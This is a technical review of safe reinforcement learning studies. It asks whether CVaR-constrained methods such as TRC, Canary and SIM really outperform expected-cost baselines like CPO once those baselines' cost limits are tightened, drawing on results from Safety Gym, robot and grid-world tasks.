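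## The trust-region study that tightened its baselines

When Kim and Oh tested TRC, their trust-region method with a CVaR constraint, they tightened the limits of the expected-cost methods they compared it with. They considered it "tricky" to compare methods with different types of constraint, so they ran CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian at three average-cost limits each and reported the best result. TRC had the highest score on every task. But the reported policies had very different cost tails, so we still don't know how much reward an expected-cost method would earn if its limit were tightened until its CVaR matched TRC's.

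### Tasks, limits and scores

The simulated experiments use the goal task from Safety Gym with three robots: a simple point robot, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each episode starts with eight hazards and one goal in random places, and a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the current one. Doggo is hard to train directly, so Kim and Oh first trained a low-level controller, without obstacles, to walk to a given spot. The safe agent only has to choose the spots for it to walk to.

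For a fourth task, they trained agents in simulation to drive a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and then ran them on the real robot without further training. Touching an obstacle ends the episode and adds a cost equal to the number of steps left.

TRC had a tail fraction α of 0.125 and a limit d of 0.025 per time step. In a normal distribution, the CVaR at α = 0.125 equals the 95th percentile. Kim and Oh explain in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* that these settings are meant to keep an agent below 25 violations in 1,000 steps with 95% probability.

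Three other CVaR methods, CPPO, WCSAC and PG-CVaR (an early policy-gradient method), had the same limit. The study ran CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian with average-cost limits of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025. It used five seeds per task for each method.

The table gives the simulation results. "Violations" is the average share of time steps spent inside a hazard, so 0.020 means 20 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps. The figure in brackets is the CVaR of that share.

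| Method | Point: score | Violations (CVaR) | Car: score | Violations (CVaR) | Doggo: score | Violations (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.9 | 0.003 (0.017) | 15.6 | 0.002 (0.016) | 11.1 | 0.004 (0.019) |
| CPO | 8.3 | 0.020 (0.058) | 12.9 | 0.011 (0.041) | 6.0 | 0.021 (0.056) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.1 | 0.022 (0.060) | 4.2 | 0.023 (0.102) | – | – |
| WCSAC | −0.2 | 0.016 (0.167) | 5.6 | 0.003 (0.067) | 10.5 | 0.001 (0.009) |
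| PG-CVaR | 0.0 | 0.026 (0.158) | −0.4 | 0.024 (0.135) | – | – |
| CPPO | −1.7 | 0.019 (0.124) | −1.2 | 0.006 (0.052) | – | – |

TRC was the only method that kept CVaR within the limit of 0.025 on all three robots. CPO's CVaR was 1.6 to 2.3 times the limit, so the results don't include TRC and CPO policies with similar tail costs.

### A more careful agent

On the point task, TRC's mean violation rate was 85% lower than CPO's, and its CVaR was 71% lower. The reduction in the mean was also larger than the reduction in CVaR on the car (82% against 61%) and on Doggo (81% against 66%). If the CVaR constraint had mainly removed bad episodes, the CVaR should have fallen by more than the mean. The pattern looks more like generally cautious behavior, which a lower limit on expected cost might also have produced.

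The score is reward divided by one plus violations, which makes it hard to tell how much this caution lowered reward. It must be an average of per-episode scores, because otherwise CPO's 8.3 on the point task, with about 20 violations per episode, would imply a reward of about 174. Rewards in Kim and Oh's later runs on the same task were between 14 and 17.

Because an episode with many violations loses nearly all its reward, the score is close to the reward multiplied by the share of clean episodes. Suppose that both agents earned 15 in every episode and that any episode with violations had many of them. TRC's score of 12.9 would then correspond to 86% clean episodes, and CPO's 8.3 to 55%. TRC could therefore score 1.55 times as high as CPO even if both earned the same reward.

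The score can also fail to reflect extra violations. Kim and Oh retrained TRC on the point task with advantage estimates based on full returns, which are noisier than its usual estimates. The score stayed about the same, but the average number of violations was high.

### What happened to the tightened runs

Kim and Oh don't say which limit produced each of CPO's reported results, but the cost formula rules some out. Every step inside a hazard costs at least 0.5, so 0.020 violations per step add at least 0.010 to the average cost, even without near misses. The point policy in the table therefore had either the loosest limit, 0.025, or a tighter one that it failed to meet. The same is true of Doggo. This reasoning ignores discounting. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps make up 63% of the weight in the constraint, whereas the violation count weights all steps equally.

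If "best" means the highest score, the other two CPO runs on the point task scored 8.3 or less. This is evidence against tightening, because clean episodes raise the score so much that a CPO policy as clean as TRC's would have scored above 8.3 with only about two thirds of TRC's reward. The tightened runs therefore either earned less than about two thirds of TRC's reward or were less clean than TRC.

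If CPO was as safe as the CVaR method but lost much more reward, that would support the CVaR constraint. If CPO was less safe, it may have failed to reach its cost limit, as it did on CarGoal1 in OmniSafe's benchmark. A better optimiser could fix that without any tail estimate.

Kim and Oh also plot final reward against total violations during training for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian at different limits on the point task. They place TRC nearest the corner with high reward and few violations, with its five seeds close together. No tightened run beat TRC on both measures. This plot is the closest the study comes to the curve of reward against CVaR that a tail-matched comparison needs. However, its horizontal axis counts every violation from the first update, so an agent that learns slowly looks unsafe even if its final policy is good. It also sums violations across episodes, so a hundred violations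 in one episode count the same as one in each of a hundred episodes.

### The limit they didn't try

An average limit of αd guarantees that the CVaR limit d is met, and here αd is 0.125 × 0.025, or about 0.0031. The lowest limit that Kim and Oh gave CPO was 0.005. TRC's mean violation rate on the point task was 0.003, which is below every average limit in the study and close to αd. By the bound from the second section, a mean of 0.003 can't produce a CVaR above 0.024, however the violations are spread. TRC's mean was therefore low enough to meet the CVaR limit without any special control of the tail.

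It would be tempting to conclude that CPO with a limit of 0.003 would have matched TRC, but violations and training cost are different quantities. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, give the cost formula for the same goal task. With x as the distance to the nearest hazard's centre, each step costs

1/(1 + exp(−10(0.2 − x))).

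The cost falls from 0.88 at the centre of a hazard, which has a radius of 0.2, to 0.5 at its edge, 0.27 at a distance of 0.1 outside the edge and 0.12 at a distance of 0.2. A robot that always stayed about 0.37 from the edge would reach the cost limit of 0.025 without any violations. TRC's training cost could therefore have been well above its violation rate, and CPO with a limit of 0.003 might have had to avoid hazards by such a wide margin that it earned little reward.

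A tail-matched repeat of the study could replace the smooth cost with a count of steps inside hazards, so that both methods limit the quantity the experimenter measures.

### When the normal formula exaggerates the tail

The normal-distribution formula behind these CVaR figures, mean + 1.647σ at this tail fraction, can overstate the tail as well as understate it. WCSAC's car policy had a mean violation rate of 0.003, so its true CVaR was at most 0.024, or 0.028 allowing for rounding, but the formula gives 0.067. On the point task, the formula gives 0.167 for WCSAC, although the true CVaR could be no more than about 0.13 given the mean.

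The formula goes wrong in this way when bad episodes are much rarer than the tail fraction. If one episode in 170 had 500 violations and the rest had none, the mean and standard deviation would closely match WCSAC's car results. Most of the worst eighth of episodes would then have no violations, which would lower the true CVaR, but the large standard deviation would still raise the formula's estimate. When every bad episode has the same cost, the formula overstates CVaR if fewer than about 5% of episodes are bad and understates it if between 5% and 12.5% are.

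WCSAC's car agent was therefore close to the CVaR limit or within it, rather than at nearly three times the limit. A designer who worries about one terrible episode in 170 could still rightly reject it, but because α = 0.125 is too large a tail fraction for that concern. TRC's own results were safer. Even allowing for rounding, its mean was low enough to keep the true CVaR at or below about 0.036 on all three simulated robots, and at or below about 0.028 on the point robot and the car.

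### The Jackal and the 1.93-fold gain

Kim and Oh report that TRC performed 1.93 times as well as the second-best method on average. This averages ratios of 1.55 on the point task, 1.21 on the car, 1.06 on Doggo and 3.91 on the Jackal. Without the Jackal, the average is 1.27. The second-best method on Doggo was WCSAC, which also uses CVaR. Compared with CPO, TRC's ratios on the three simulated tasks are 1.55, 1.21 and 1.85.

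The Jackal figure equals the ratio of the reward sums on the real robot, 12.5 for TRC and 3.2 for CPO, whereas the other three figures are ratios of scores.

| Method | Reward | Violations (CVaR) | Episodes that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.5 | 0.004 (0.024) | 0 of 10 |
| CPO | 3.2 | 0.276 (0.704) | 4 of 10 |
| WCSAC | −0.6 | 0.000 (0.000) | 0 of 10 |

WCSAC avoided collisions but earned no reward. Kim and Oh suggest that its multiplier rose steeply after early violations and made the agent far too cautious.

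CPO would have avoided most of its four collisions if its policy had met even its loosest average limit. A policy with an average cost of 0.025 can spend at most about 5% of its steps in violation, because each violation costs at least 0.5. CPO's violation rate on the real robot was 27.6%. Either CPO never met its limit in simulation, or the policy behaved differently on the real robot, and neither is a reason to prefer CVaR to the mean.

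The Jackal task also resembles the crash example because one collision adds a large cost and ends the episode. This makes it a poor test of whether CVaR has an advantage in principle.

Ten episodes is also a very small sample. A robot that crashes in a quarter of its episodes would still complete ten in a row without a crash about 6% of the time. The difference between zero and four collisions has a two-sided p-value of 0.09 in an exact test, which is suggestive but could be due to chance.

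### CVaR methods that did worse than CPO

CPPO and PG-CVaR, which constrain CVaR, both scored around zero or below on the point robot and the car. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which limit average cost, did much better. On the point task, CPPO and CPO had almost equal mean violation rates (0.019 and 0.020), but CPPO earned a negative score and its CVaR, by the normal formula, was about twice as high (0.124 against 0.058).

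A CVaR constraint alone therefore does not ensure a short tail. Kim and Oh blame noisy CVaR estimates and the Lagrangian update, and they say violations fluctuated widely during training for both methods. If they are right, the quality of the training method mattered more in this study than the choice between CVaR and the mean. That helps a designer choosing software, but it weakens the claim that TRC beat CPO *because of* its constraint.

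CPPO and PG-CVaR also had only one limit each, while the expected-cost methods had three. A different limit probably wouldn't have helped much with agents that had barely learned the task, though different multiplier settings might have.

### The same program at two tail fractions

*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* contains a cleaner test. Off-policy TRC reuses stored experience from earlier policies, so it learns from fewer steps. Kim and Oh ran the same program at α = 0.125 and at α = 1, where CVaR equals the mean. They called the α = 1 version OffCPO. Both versions had a limit of 0.025. The tasks were HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2d, the three Safety Gym robots and the Jackal, with five seeds each.

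The large advantage in score disappeared, and Kim and Oh describe the two versions' scores as similar, with OffCPO ahead on HalfCheetah. The CVaR version had fewer total violations on HalfCheetah, the point robot and the car, and about the same number on Walker2d and Doggo. Any stricter constraint should reduce violations, and Kim and Oh didn't lower OffCPO's limit to see whether it could achieve the same reduction.

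OffCPO, with an untightened limit on average cost, also scored higher than the original TRC and had fewer total violations during training. Better use of data made up for the lack of a tail constraint, at least on these two measures. Part of the reduction in violations comes from faster learning, since an agent that learns sooner spends less time driving badly. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that CPO's excess violations show a need for risk constraints.

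The size of each training batch also had a large effect. On the point task with α = 0.125, Kim and Oh varied only the batch size:

| Steps per batch | Reward | Mean violations | Total violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 17.1 | 0.0024 | 85,211 |
| 5,000 | 14.6 | 0.0007 | 45,238 |
| 10,000 | 14.6 | 0.0007 | 27,951 |

Increasing the batch size from 2,000 to 5,000 steps cut mean violations by about 70% and reward by 14%, with the constraint and its limit unchanged. An experimenter who changed the constraint and the batch size together could easily mistake one effect for the other. At the standard batch size of 5,000, the mean also implies a CVaR of violations of no more than about 0.006, less than a quarter of the nominal limit of 0.025, so the agent avoided hazards much more than the limit required.

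Kim and Oh also varied the tail fraction α for both versions of TRC on the point task. Larger values gave more reward and more violations. This shows that α controls how cautious the policy is, but so does d, and they didn't lower d at α = 1 for comparison.

### Later methods from the same group

Kim and colleagues followed this work with SDAC, which trains a network to predict the whole distribution of costs but still limits the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They acknowledge that this sum, unlike CVaR, does not meet the technical definition of a coherent risk measure, and that limiting it may reduce uncertainty rather than risk.

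They tested SDAC in Safety Gym with the point and car robots, each on a goal task and a button task, in which the robot must press the right button. They set α to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and kept the limit at 0.025. At α = 1, the average cost settled almost exactly at the limit on three of the four tasks and above it on the car's button task. At α = 0.25, the average cost was below the limit on all four, and SDAC had 1.78 times fewer total violations on average than the second-best algorithm.

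On the car's button task, SDAC with α = 0.25 had both the fewest violations and the highest reward of the methods compared. But the α = 1 version had exceeded its limit on average cost there, so it needed a margin. Constraining the CVaR at α = 0.25 adds a margin of 1.27 standard deviations. Lowering the average limit would also add one, but Kim and colleagues didn't include such a run. They also judged success by whether the *average* cost was under the limit, which doesn't establish that the CVaR was. Their legged-robot experiments all used α = 1, so they provide no evidence about tails.

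On the point goal task, five million steps took 8.0 hours with SDAC, 4.9 with off-policy TRC and 2.6 with CPO. Anyone adding the missing runs could therefore train CPO at three different limits in about the time one SDAC run takes, although CPO learned less from the same number of steps.

In 2024, the group dropped expected-cost methods from its comparisons. In *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Kim, Cho and colleagues constrain spectral risk measures, which average all outcomes but give worse ones more weight. CVaR is a special case that weights all outcomes in the tail equally and ignores the rest. They prove that their method, SRCPO, converges to the best policy under such a constraint in small problems with finitely many states and actions.

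They compared SRCPO with five other risk-constrained methods, including CPPO, CVaR-CPO and SDAC, at a tail fraction of 0.25. On every task, SRCPO earned the most reward of the methods whose average cost was under the limit. This result helps in choosing among CVaR methods, but it isn't evidence about whether to use one. CVaR-CPO may also have been at a disadvantage, because they removed the accumulated cost from its input, as they did for SRCPO, to compare all the methods on equal terms.

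In one experiment, on the point goal task, they did compare the cost tails of policies with similar average costs. They trained policies under CVaR and two measures that penalise the very worst outcomes more heavily, choosing risk levels that kept the average costs similar, and then ran the trained policies for 500 episodes. The CVaR policy had the widest gap between its median cost and its 99th percentile.

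That result supports the idea that the form of a constraint can change the tail without changing the mean. It also shows a weakness of CVaR, which gives a cost just inside the worst quarter the same weight as a catastrophic one. But the comparison needs more seeds to rule out chance differences between policies, and it lacks a policy trained with an expected-cost limit tightened to the same mean cost. SRCPO could train that policy without a new algorithm, since its risk measures reduce to the mean at their lowest risk level.

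## Comparisons that left the average limit alone or changed the cost

Kim and Oh tried lower average limits, but several other tests of CVaR constraints kept the average-cost baseline at the nominal limit or applied its limit to a different cost. Readers then have to work out how much of the reported gap a lower limit would have closed.

### A probability limit on three tasks

*Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) first presented the method that enforces the Cantelli constraint. The September 2026 version, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, calls the method Canary and compares it with CPPO, CVaR-CPO and CPO, using 30 seeds per task.

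The target was a probability of at most 0.02 of exceeding the cost limit. The limit was 100 on PointGoal, 5.5 on IcyLake and 150 on EcoAnt, where cost is the energy drawn from the battery. CPPO and CVaR-CPO had to keep the CVaR of the worst 2% of episodes within the same limits. The figures below are averages over the second half of training, not results of finished policies on fresh episodes.

| Task | Method | Violation probability | Reward |
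|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | CPO | 0.030 | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPPO | 0.048 | 48 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 0.060 | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 0.015 | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | CPPO, all 12 settings in the first search | 0.32–0.37 | about 1 |

Canary's violation rates can be estimated from how badly a normal curve fitted its costs. The estimates are roughly 0.001 on EcoAnt and 0.009 on PointGoal, both within the target.

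CVaR constraints did not consistently reduce violations. On EcoAnt, CPPO had 60% more violations and 76% less reward than CPO. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO had 75% fewer violations and 47% less reward than CPO.

### A breach signal instead of a lower limit

Tangri and Calliess gave CPO a cost of 1 if an episode's total energy or hazard cost exceeded its limit and 0 otherwise, then limited the average of this signal to 0.02 instead of limiting the energy or hazard cost itself. The average is the violation probability, so CPO had exactly the right target. But an episode that used 149 of its 150 units of energy received the same cost as one that used 20, so CPO could not learn from the signal that the first was close to the limit.

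If a batch on EcoAnt holds 20 episodes, one from each parallel simulation, and the violation probability is 0.02, two thirds of such batches contain no violation. CPO then estimates the probability as zero and optimizes for reward. A single violation raises the estimate to 0.05, well over the limit. The estimate is therefore never close to 0.02, which may be why CPO ended up above its target on both tasks.

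For the same reason, lowering the limit on this signal from 0.02 to 0.01 would change little. Each batch would still appear either perfectly safe or in violation. A useful tightened baseline would go back to the original cost and limit average energy to, say, 100, 60 or 30. Every episode uses some energy, so each one would help CPO estimate how close it is to the limit.

The guaranteed average limit, αd, is only 3 on EcoAnt. A robot that has to walk probably needs a much looser limit, and finding it would require a sweep.

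Tangri and Calliess ruled out such a sweep. In the February 2026 version, they excluded from their manual search any setting that would alter the safety objective, so that all the methods had the same target. This rule is reasonable for testing whether a method satisfies the limit it is given, but wrong for a designer who only cares about the resulting policy, because an average limit of 150 and a CVaR limit of 150 constrain behaviour differently.

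### CVaR runs that missed their own constraint

A policy whose CVaR at α = 0.02 is within the limit can exceed that limit in at most 2% of episodes. CPPO's policies on EcoAnt exceeded it in 4.8%, so on average they failed the CVaR constraint as well as the probability target. Meeting the CVaR constraint therefore can't explain their low reward. The same is true on IcyLake, where about a third of episodes exceeded the limit.

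CVaR-CPO's violation probability of 0.015 on PointGoal is consistent with meeting its CVaR constraint but doesn't prove that it did. If those violations were severe enough, the worst 2% could still average more than 100.

Better tuning is unlikely to fix CPPO's poor results here. On EcoAnt, raising the gain (how strongly the penalty reacts to a violation) to 600 reduced violations, but only to about twice the target. Gains of 1,200 and above made training unstable and destroyed the reward. On IcyLake, all 12 settings gave nearly the same result, even with the multiplier at its maximum. Tangri and Calliess conclude that the CVaR penalty gave CPPO no usable direction for improvement at this tail fraction, so CPPO behaved like ordinary PPO.

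The search partly explains the low reward on EcoAnt, though, because it ranked settings by how well the policy kept to the violation target and used reward only to break ties. A setting with a lower gain might have earned a reward above 48, but with more violations.

EcoAnt may also be a task where CVaR gives an unusually weak signal. In the February version, the episode ends as soon as the battery is empty. If the September version keeps that rule and the limit equals the battery's capacity, no episode can use more than 150 plus the energy of one step. That energy is half the sum of the squared motor commands, which is at most 4 for eight motors with commands between −1 and 1. Even if every episode emptied the battery, the CVaR could not exceed 154.

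On that reading, CPPO's policies exceeded their CVaR limit by less than 3% but breached it more than twice as often as allowed. Because the multiplier reacts to this small excess in CVaR, it needs a very large gain to have any effect. That fits the tuning record, in which EcoAnt needed by far the highest gain. A measure of how far past empty a battery goes is of little use to a designer who wants to limit how often it runs out.

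The EcoAnt result is still evidence against choosing CPPO for a similar task, and it agrees with CPPO's scores of zero or below in the TRC study. But it isn't evidence about policies that satisfy a CVaR constraint, because CPPO didn't produce any.

### What CVaR-CPO's caution cost on PointGoal

On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO was safer than CPO but earned less reward, so the two results lie at different points of the trade-off between safety and reward. CPO exceeded its target threefold, while CVaR-CPO stayed somewhat below the same target. To compare them, we need to know how much reward CPO would have earned at a violation probability of 0.015.

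A crude baseline is a robot that runs CPO's policy in a quarter of episodes and stands still in the rest, with no reward and no cost. Its violation probability would be 0.06/4 = 0.015, and its reward would be 12.1/4, or about 3.0. CVaR-CPO's reward was 6.4, so its policy did much better than simply standing still more often.

A tightened method should also do better than that floor, because an agent usually gives up the least rewarding risks first. For example, the tightened policy would earn about 6.1, close to CVaR-CPO's result, if reward grew with the square root of the violation probability, but only 3.0 if reward grew in proportion to it. We can't tell from the two published points which curve is more accurate, so a lower average limit could explain all of this gap or hardly any of it.

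Averaging over training can also hide swings in the violation rate, since an average of 0.015 could come from a policy that stays near 0.015 or from one that alternates between 0 and 0.03. Tangri and Calliess measured such swings by dividing the second half of each run into 12 blocks, calculating the violation rate in each, and subtracting the variation expected from chance. With 100 episodes per block and a true rate of 0.03, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 0.017, so the raw rates would vary substantially even for a policy that never changed. The same correction would be useful for checking a tightened Lagrangian run.

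### The safety margin that Canary needs

Canary's violation rates are low because its constraint is strict. At a violation probability of 0.02, Cantelli's inequality requires the mean cost to be seven standard deviations below the limit. If we knew the shape of the cost distribution, a smaller margin would be enough. The table shows how much average energy each constraint would allow on EcoAnt under two invented distributions.

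| Constraint, with a cost limit of 150 | Normal costs, σ = 10 | Exponential costs |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability at most 0.02 | 129.5 | 38.3 |
| CVaR of the worst 2% at most 150 | 125.8 | 30.5 |
| Cantelli constraint | 80 | 18.8 |

Canary would leave 38% of the permitted average energy unused in the normal case and about half in the exponential case. The loss in reward depends on how much further the robot could have walked with the extra energy.

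In both columns, the mean determines the whole distribution. CPO with an average limit of 80 in the first column, or 18.8 in the second, would therefore allow exactly the same policies as Canary, and would not need a second critic or an extended state. Canary has an advantage in principle only if policies with the same mean differ in spread, and the comparison with CPO's breach signal can't show whether they do on these tasks.

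The February version reported that, with a battery of 500 and a permitted depletion probability of 10%, Canary's predecessor, VaR-CPO, was the only method that never emptied the battery during training. Tangri and Calliess explain that VaR-CPO learns from energy use and doesn't need to experience failures, whereas CPO and CPPO have to risk emptying the battery to find the limit.

An agent trained with a tightened limit on average energy would share that advantage, since it too would learn from every unit of energy. The agents also started training within the safe region, so an average limit well below 500 might have kept them there. With a battery of 50, all the agents started outside the safe region. VaR-CPO recovered and earned competitive reward, while CPO and CPPO struggled to earn any reward within the safe region. CPO again received only the breach signal, and the study used five seeds.

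Canary's theoretical guarantee bounds how far an update can overshoot, but the bound is infinite in these experiments. It contains 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for costs, and Tangri and Calliess did not discount costs (γ = 1). The practical case for Canary therefore rests on the measured violation rates.

### A frozen lake that defeats a lower average limit

The February version of IcyLake contains a much better argument for a tail constraint. An agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid to reach a goal and earns a reward of 1. Each deep-snow tile adds a cost of 2. Each ice tile adds 0.5, but the agent has a 10% chance of slipping on it and incurring another 10, so the average cost is 1.5. The total cost should stay below 15 with 95% probability.

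Suppose one route has six snow tiles and another has six ice tiles. Two or more slips break the limit:

| Route | Mean cost | Violation probability | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Ice | 9 | 11.4% | 26.4 |

As in the two-roads example, the route with the lower mean cost has the longer tail, so no limit on average cost can allow the snow route and exclude the dangerous ice route. A limit of 12 or more allows both, and a limit between 9 and 12 forbids a full crossing on snow but still allows one on ice. A CVaR limit of 15 allows the snow route and excludes the ice route.

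The trained agents behaved much as this calculation suggests. PPO and CPO both learned to take the shortest path, across ice. CPPO met the constraint on average but still violated it at times, and VaR-CPO stayed entirely on the snow. All four reached the goal, so avoiding the ice did not prevent the agents from completing the task.

Tangri and Calliess say that PPO and CPO preferred the ice because it had a lower average cost. That can't explain PPO's preference, because PPO isn't given the cost. The length of the route is a more likely explanation. This doesn't change the conclusion about average limits, because lowering CPO's limit would still have pushed it towards the ice.

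A tightened baseline is less likely to explain this result than any other in this group. However, Tangri and Calliess ran only five seeds, on a tiny grid built specifically to make average cost misleading. The comparison shows that a tail constraint can find a policy that no average limit would produce, but not how often realistic tasks have this structure.

CPPO's partial success was not repeated in the September version, where CPPO broke the cost limit in about a third of episodes. That version lowered both the permitted violation probability, from 0.05 to 0.02, and the cost limit, from 15 to 5.5, so we can't attribute the failure to the smaller tail fraction alone.

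### PPO with a margin for the spread

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, compared two Lagrangian versions of PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-CVaR, on two tasks. They report that PPO-CVaR performed better and had lower costs.

They used a tail fraction of 0.5 and the normal formula, which turns the constraint into

mean + 0.80σ ≤ limit.

The cost limit in their main experiments was 18. If they also used it in this test, a policy whose costs had a standard deviation of 10 had to keep its average cost at or below 10, and one with a standard deviation of 20 had to keep it at or below 2. PPO-CVaR was in effect a PPO-Lagrangian agent whose average limit tightened as its costs became more spread out.

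The lower cost is therefore expected, and a fixed limit of about 10 could have produced it. The higher reward is harder to explain, because every policy that keeps CVaR within 18 also keeps the average within 18. The policy that PPO-CVaR found also met PPO-Lagrangian's limit, so PPO-Lagrangian must have failed to find it.

One possible reason is that the margin changes during training. Costs vary widely while the agent is still unskilled, which makes the limit strict at first and looser later. Another is that PPO-Lagrangian's usual swings around its limit lower its reward. It is unclear whether a tighter limit would remove these problems, so this test, more than most, needs the missing run of PPO-Lagrangian with a lower limit. If that run caught up, tightening would be enough; otherwise, the remaining gap could be credited to the changing margin.

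However, the test provides very little evidence about rare disasters, because Hoang and colleagues compare rewards and expected costs, not the costs of the worst episodes. And at α = 0.5, the "tail" is the worst half of all episodes. In the ten-episode example, the erratic policy's CVaR is 38 at α = 0.5 but 75 at α = 0.2.

SIM changes the cost signal in a way that resembles CPO's breach signal. It labels an episode "good" if its reward is high and its total cost is at most 18, and "bad" if its reward is low or its cost exceeds 18. The policy then learns to imitate the good episodes and avoid the bad ones.

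Under an average limit, an episode with a cost of 6 can offset one with a cost of 30. SIM labels the second episode bad regardless of the first. If the policy could eliminate every episode with a cost above 18, the average could not exceed 18 either. SIM's goal is therefore stricter than that of the average-limit methods it was tested against, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it doesn't require estimating CVaR.

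Hoang and colleagues report that SIM earned the highest reward of the safe methods on all six navigation tasks, with six seeds each. They did not lower the baselines' limits. SIM earned more reward despite its stricter goal, which again suggests better training. Its training was helped by starting from a policy that PPO-Lagrangian had already trained under a looser limit of 28. On the car's button task, that starting policy's reward rose from 5.3 after 10 million steps to 14.4 after 30 million, so the length of this first phase matters a great deal.

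Tightened training could also use a loose start. An agent held to a strict limit from the beginning may never experience a successful episode. Training at a limit of 28 first and lowering it afterwards would let the agent learn the task before it learns to meet the stricter limit. This is the warm start described earlier, and there is some evidence that it helps.

In the CVaR version of SIM, an episode counts as good only if its cost is at most 18 − 0.80σ. This is a tightened limit that applies to single episodes and adjusts to the spread of the batch. Hoang and colleagues report that this version earned more reward than the other methods at the same expected cost. Comparing methods at the same expected cost is fairer than comparing them at the same nominal limit, but it doesn't show which method had the milder worst episodes.

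### CPPO's original results

CPPO looked much better in its first publication, where it limited bad *rewards* and there was no safety cost. Ying and colleagues trained it on five simulated locomotion tasks with ten seeds each. The table gives the average reward, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets. PG-CMDP is an earlier CVaR method, and VPG is plain policy gradient without PPO's safeguards.

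| Task | PPO | CPPO | VPG | PG-CMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372 (301) | 3,515 (247) | 13 (0) | 7 (4) |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 (947) | 3,681 (1,121) | 897 (531) | 929 (563) |
| Walker2d | 2,946 (944) | 3,194 (648) | 629 (229) | 597 (220) |
| Swimmer | 122 (8) | 183 (46) | 48 (11) | 55 (19) |
| Hopper | 2,726 (886) | 3,145 (158) | 888 (210) | 1,039 (21) |

CPPO had the highest average on all five tasks, which is mildly encouraging, but only the Swimmer result is clearly more than chance. CPPO's lead over PPO is about four times its standard error on Swimmer and between 0.7 and 1.5 times on the other four tasks.

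The results for the two older methods, VPG and PG-CMDP, again show how much the optimiser matters. Both earned a small fraction of PPO's reward on most tasks, and PG-CMDP did no better than VPG on Ant or Walker2d despite its CVaR constraint.

Ying and colleagues suggest that penalising episodes with low reward also raises the average reward. This is plausible for a robot that sometimes falls over, because avoiding falls improves both the worst episodes and the average. The reasoning doesn't apply when the safety cost conflicts with reward, such as when driving carefully past a hazard takes longer.

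In the robustness tests, with a changed robot mass or noisy sensors, CPPO did particularly well on Swimmer and Hopper. But even without any disturbance, CPPO earned 50% more than PPO on Swimmer and 15% more on Hopper, so it could lose the same share of its reward as PPO and still earn more. The share of reward that each policy retains would be a better measure of robustness.

That measure would also need care, because low sensitivity to disturbance is useful only in a policy that does the task. VPG and PG-CMDP lost little reward under disturbance because they earned little to begin with.

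A proof in the same paper bounds how much average reward can be lost to CPPO's constraint, provided some policy satisfies it. If M is the highest possible return and J is the best average return without the constraint, the constrained optimum earns at least (J − (1 − α)M)/α. With α = 0.1 and J at 95% of M, this guarantees half of M. With J at 90% of M, the guaranteed return falls to zero. The actual loss may be much smaller, but at this α the theorem gives a useful guarantee only when the best unconstrained policy averages close to the maximum return.

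These experiments have no equivalent of a tightened average limit. It would mean demanding a higher average reward, which PPO already maximises. The original results are therefore not evidence for or against choosing CPPO over PPO-Lagrangian with a lower cost limit.

### Quantile and per-step constraints

Jung and colleagues' quantile constraint limits the probability of a violation directly, and an average limit with the same nominal value is a weak baseline for it. Suppose episode costs are exponentially distributed, the limit is 25, and the quantile method allows violations in 10% of episodes. An agent with an average cost of 25 exceeds the limit in 37% of episodes. Lowering the average limit to 10.9 reduces this to about 10%.

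We should therefore expect a drop from 37% to 10% when a quantile method works as designed, even on a task where it has no advantage over tightening. To show an advantage, the method would have to earn more reward than the average-limit agent does at 10.9. If the aim is to avoid severe episodes, the comparison should also report how far violations exceed the limit.

Whether a tightened baseline could close a gap with the certainty-equivalent method of Lee and colleagues depends on the type of cost. When each step costs 0 or 1, a per-step CVaR limit is equivalent to an average-cost limit, as noted earlier. In episodes of 1,000 steps, a per-step CVaR limit of 0.25 at α = 0.1 matches an average limit of 25 hazard steps, ignoring discounting. Any difference in reward between the two must then come from training.

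With graded costs, such as collision force, no average limit reproduces the per-step constraint in general. An experiment meant to show the method's advantage should use such a cost and compare the two methods at the same measured per-step CVaR. Also comparing episode totals would show whether the agent avoids concentrating its violent contacts in a few episodes.

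## Whether the agent behaves differently in its worst episodes

An agent can lower its CVaR by changing its strategy, such as by taking a safer route or escaping trouble more quickly, or just by moving more slowly in every episode. Cost totals alone rarely show which happened. Tasks where an observer can see which route the agent took, or what it did when something went wrong, provide better evidence.

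Most methods tested on such tasks are off-policy and built on soft actor-critic (SAC). Their results show what a tail constraint can do, but they don't measure how well PPO variants perform.

### The tail that WCSAC penalises

WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic) is the usual CVaR baseline. It replaces SAC-Lagrangian's cost critic with one that predicts the distribution of future cost, either as a Gaussian or as a set of quantiles. The policy objective then subtracts λ times the CVaR of future cost, given the current state and action.

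As Tetteh and Fleming point out, that quantity can differ from the CVaR of whole episodes. Suppose one layout in ten is so crowded that every run through it costs 100, while runs through the other nine cost 0. The CVaR over episodes at α = 0.1 is then 100. But the robot's sensors reveal the layout at the first step, so the cost is certain from then on. The critic predicts a CVaR of 100 in crowded layouts and 0 in the others, which averages 10, the same as the mean cost. WCSAC's penalty is therefore an ordinary expected-cost penalty in this case, and it differs from one only when the cost is still uncertain after the agent has seen its surroundings.

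### Which tails are controllable

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 25. They call a task's tail controllable if at least one tested policy is tail-safe without losing much reward. A method counts as safe on a task only if every seed passes.

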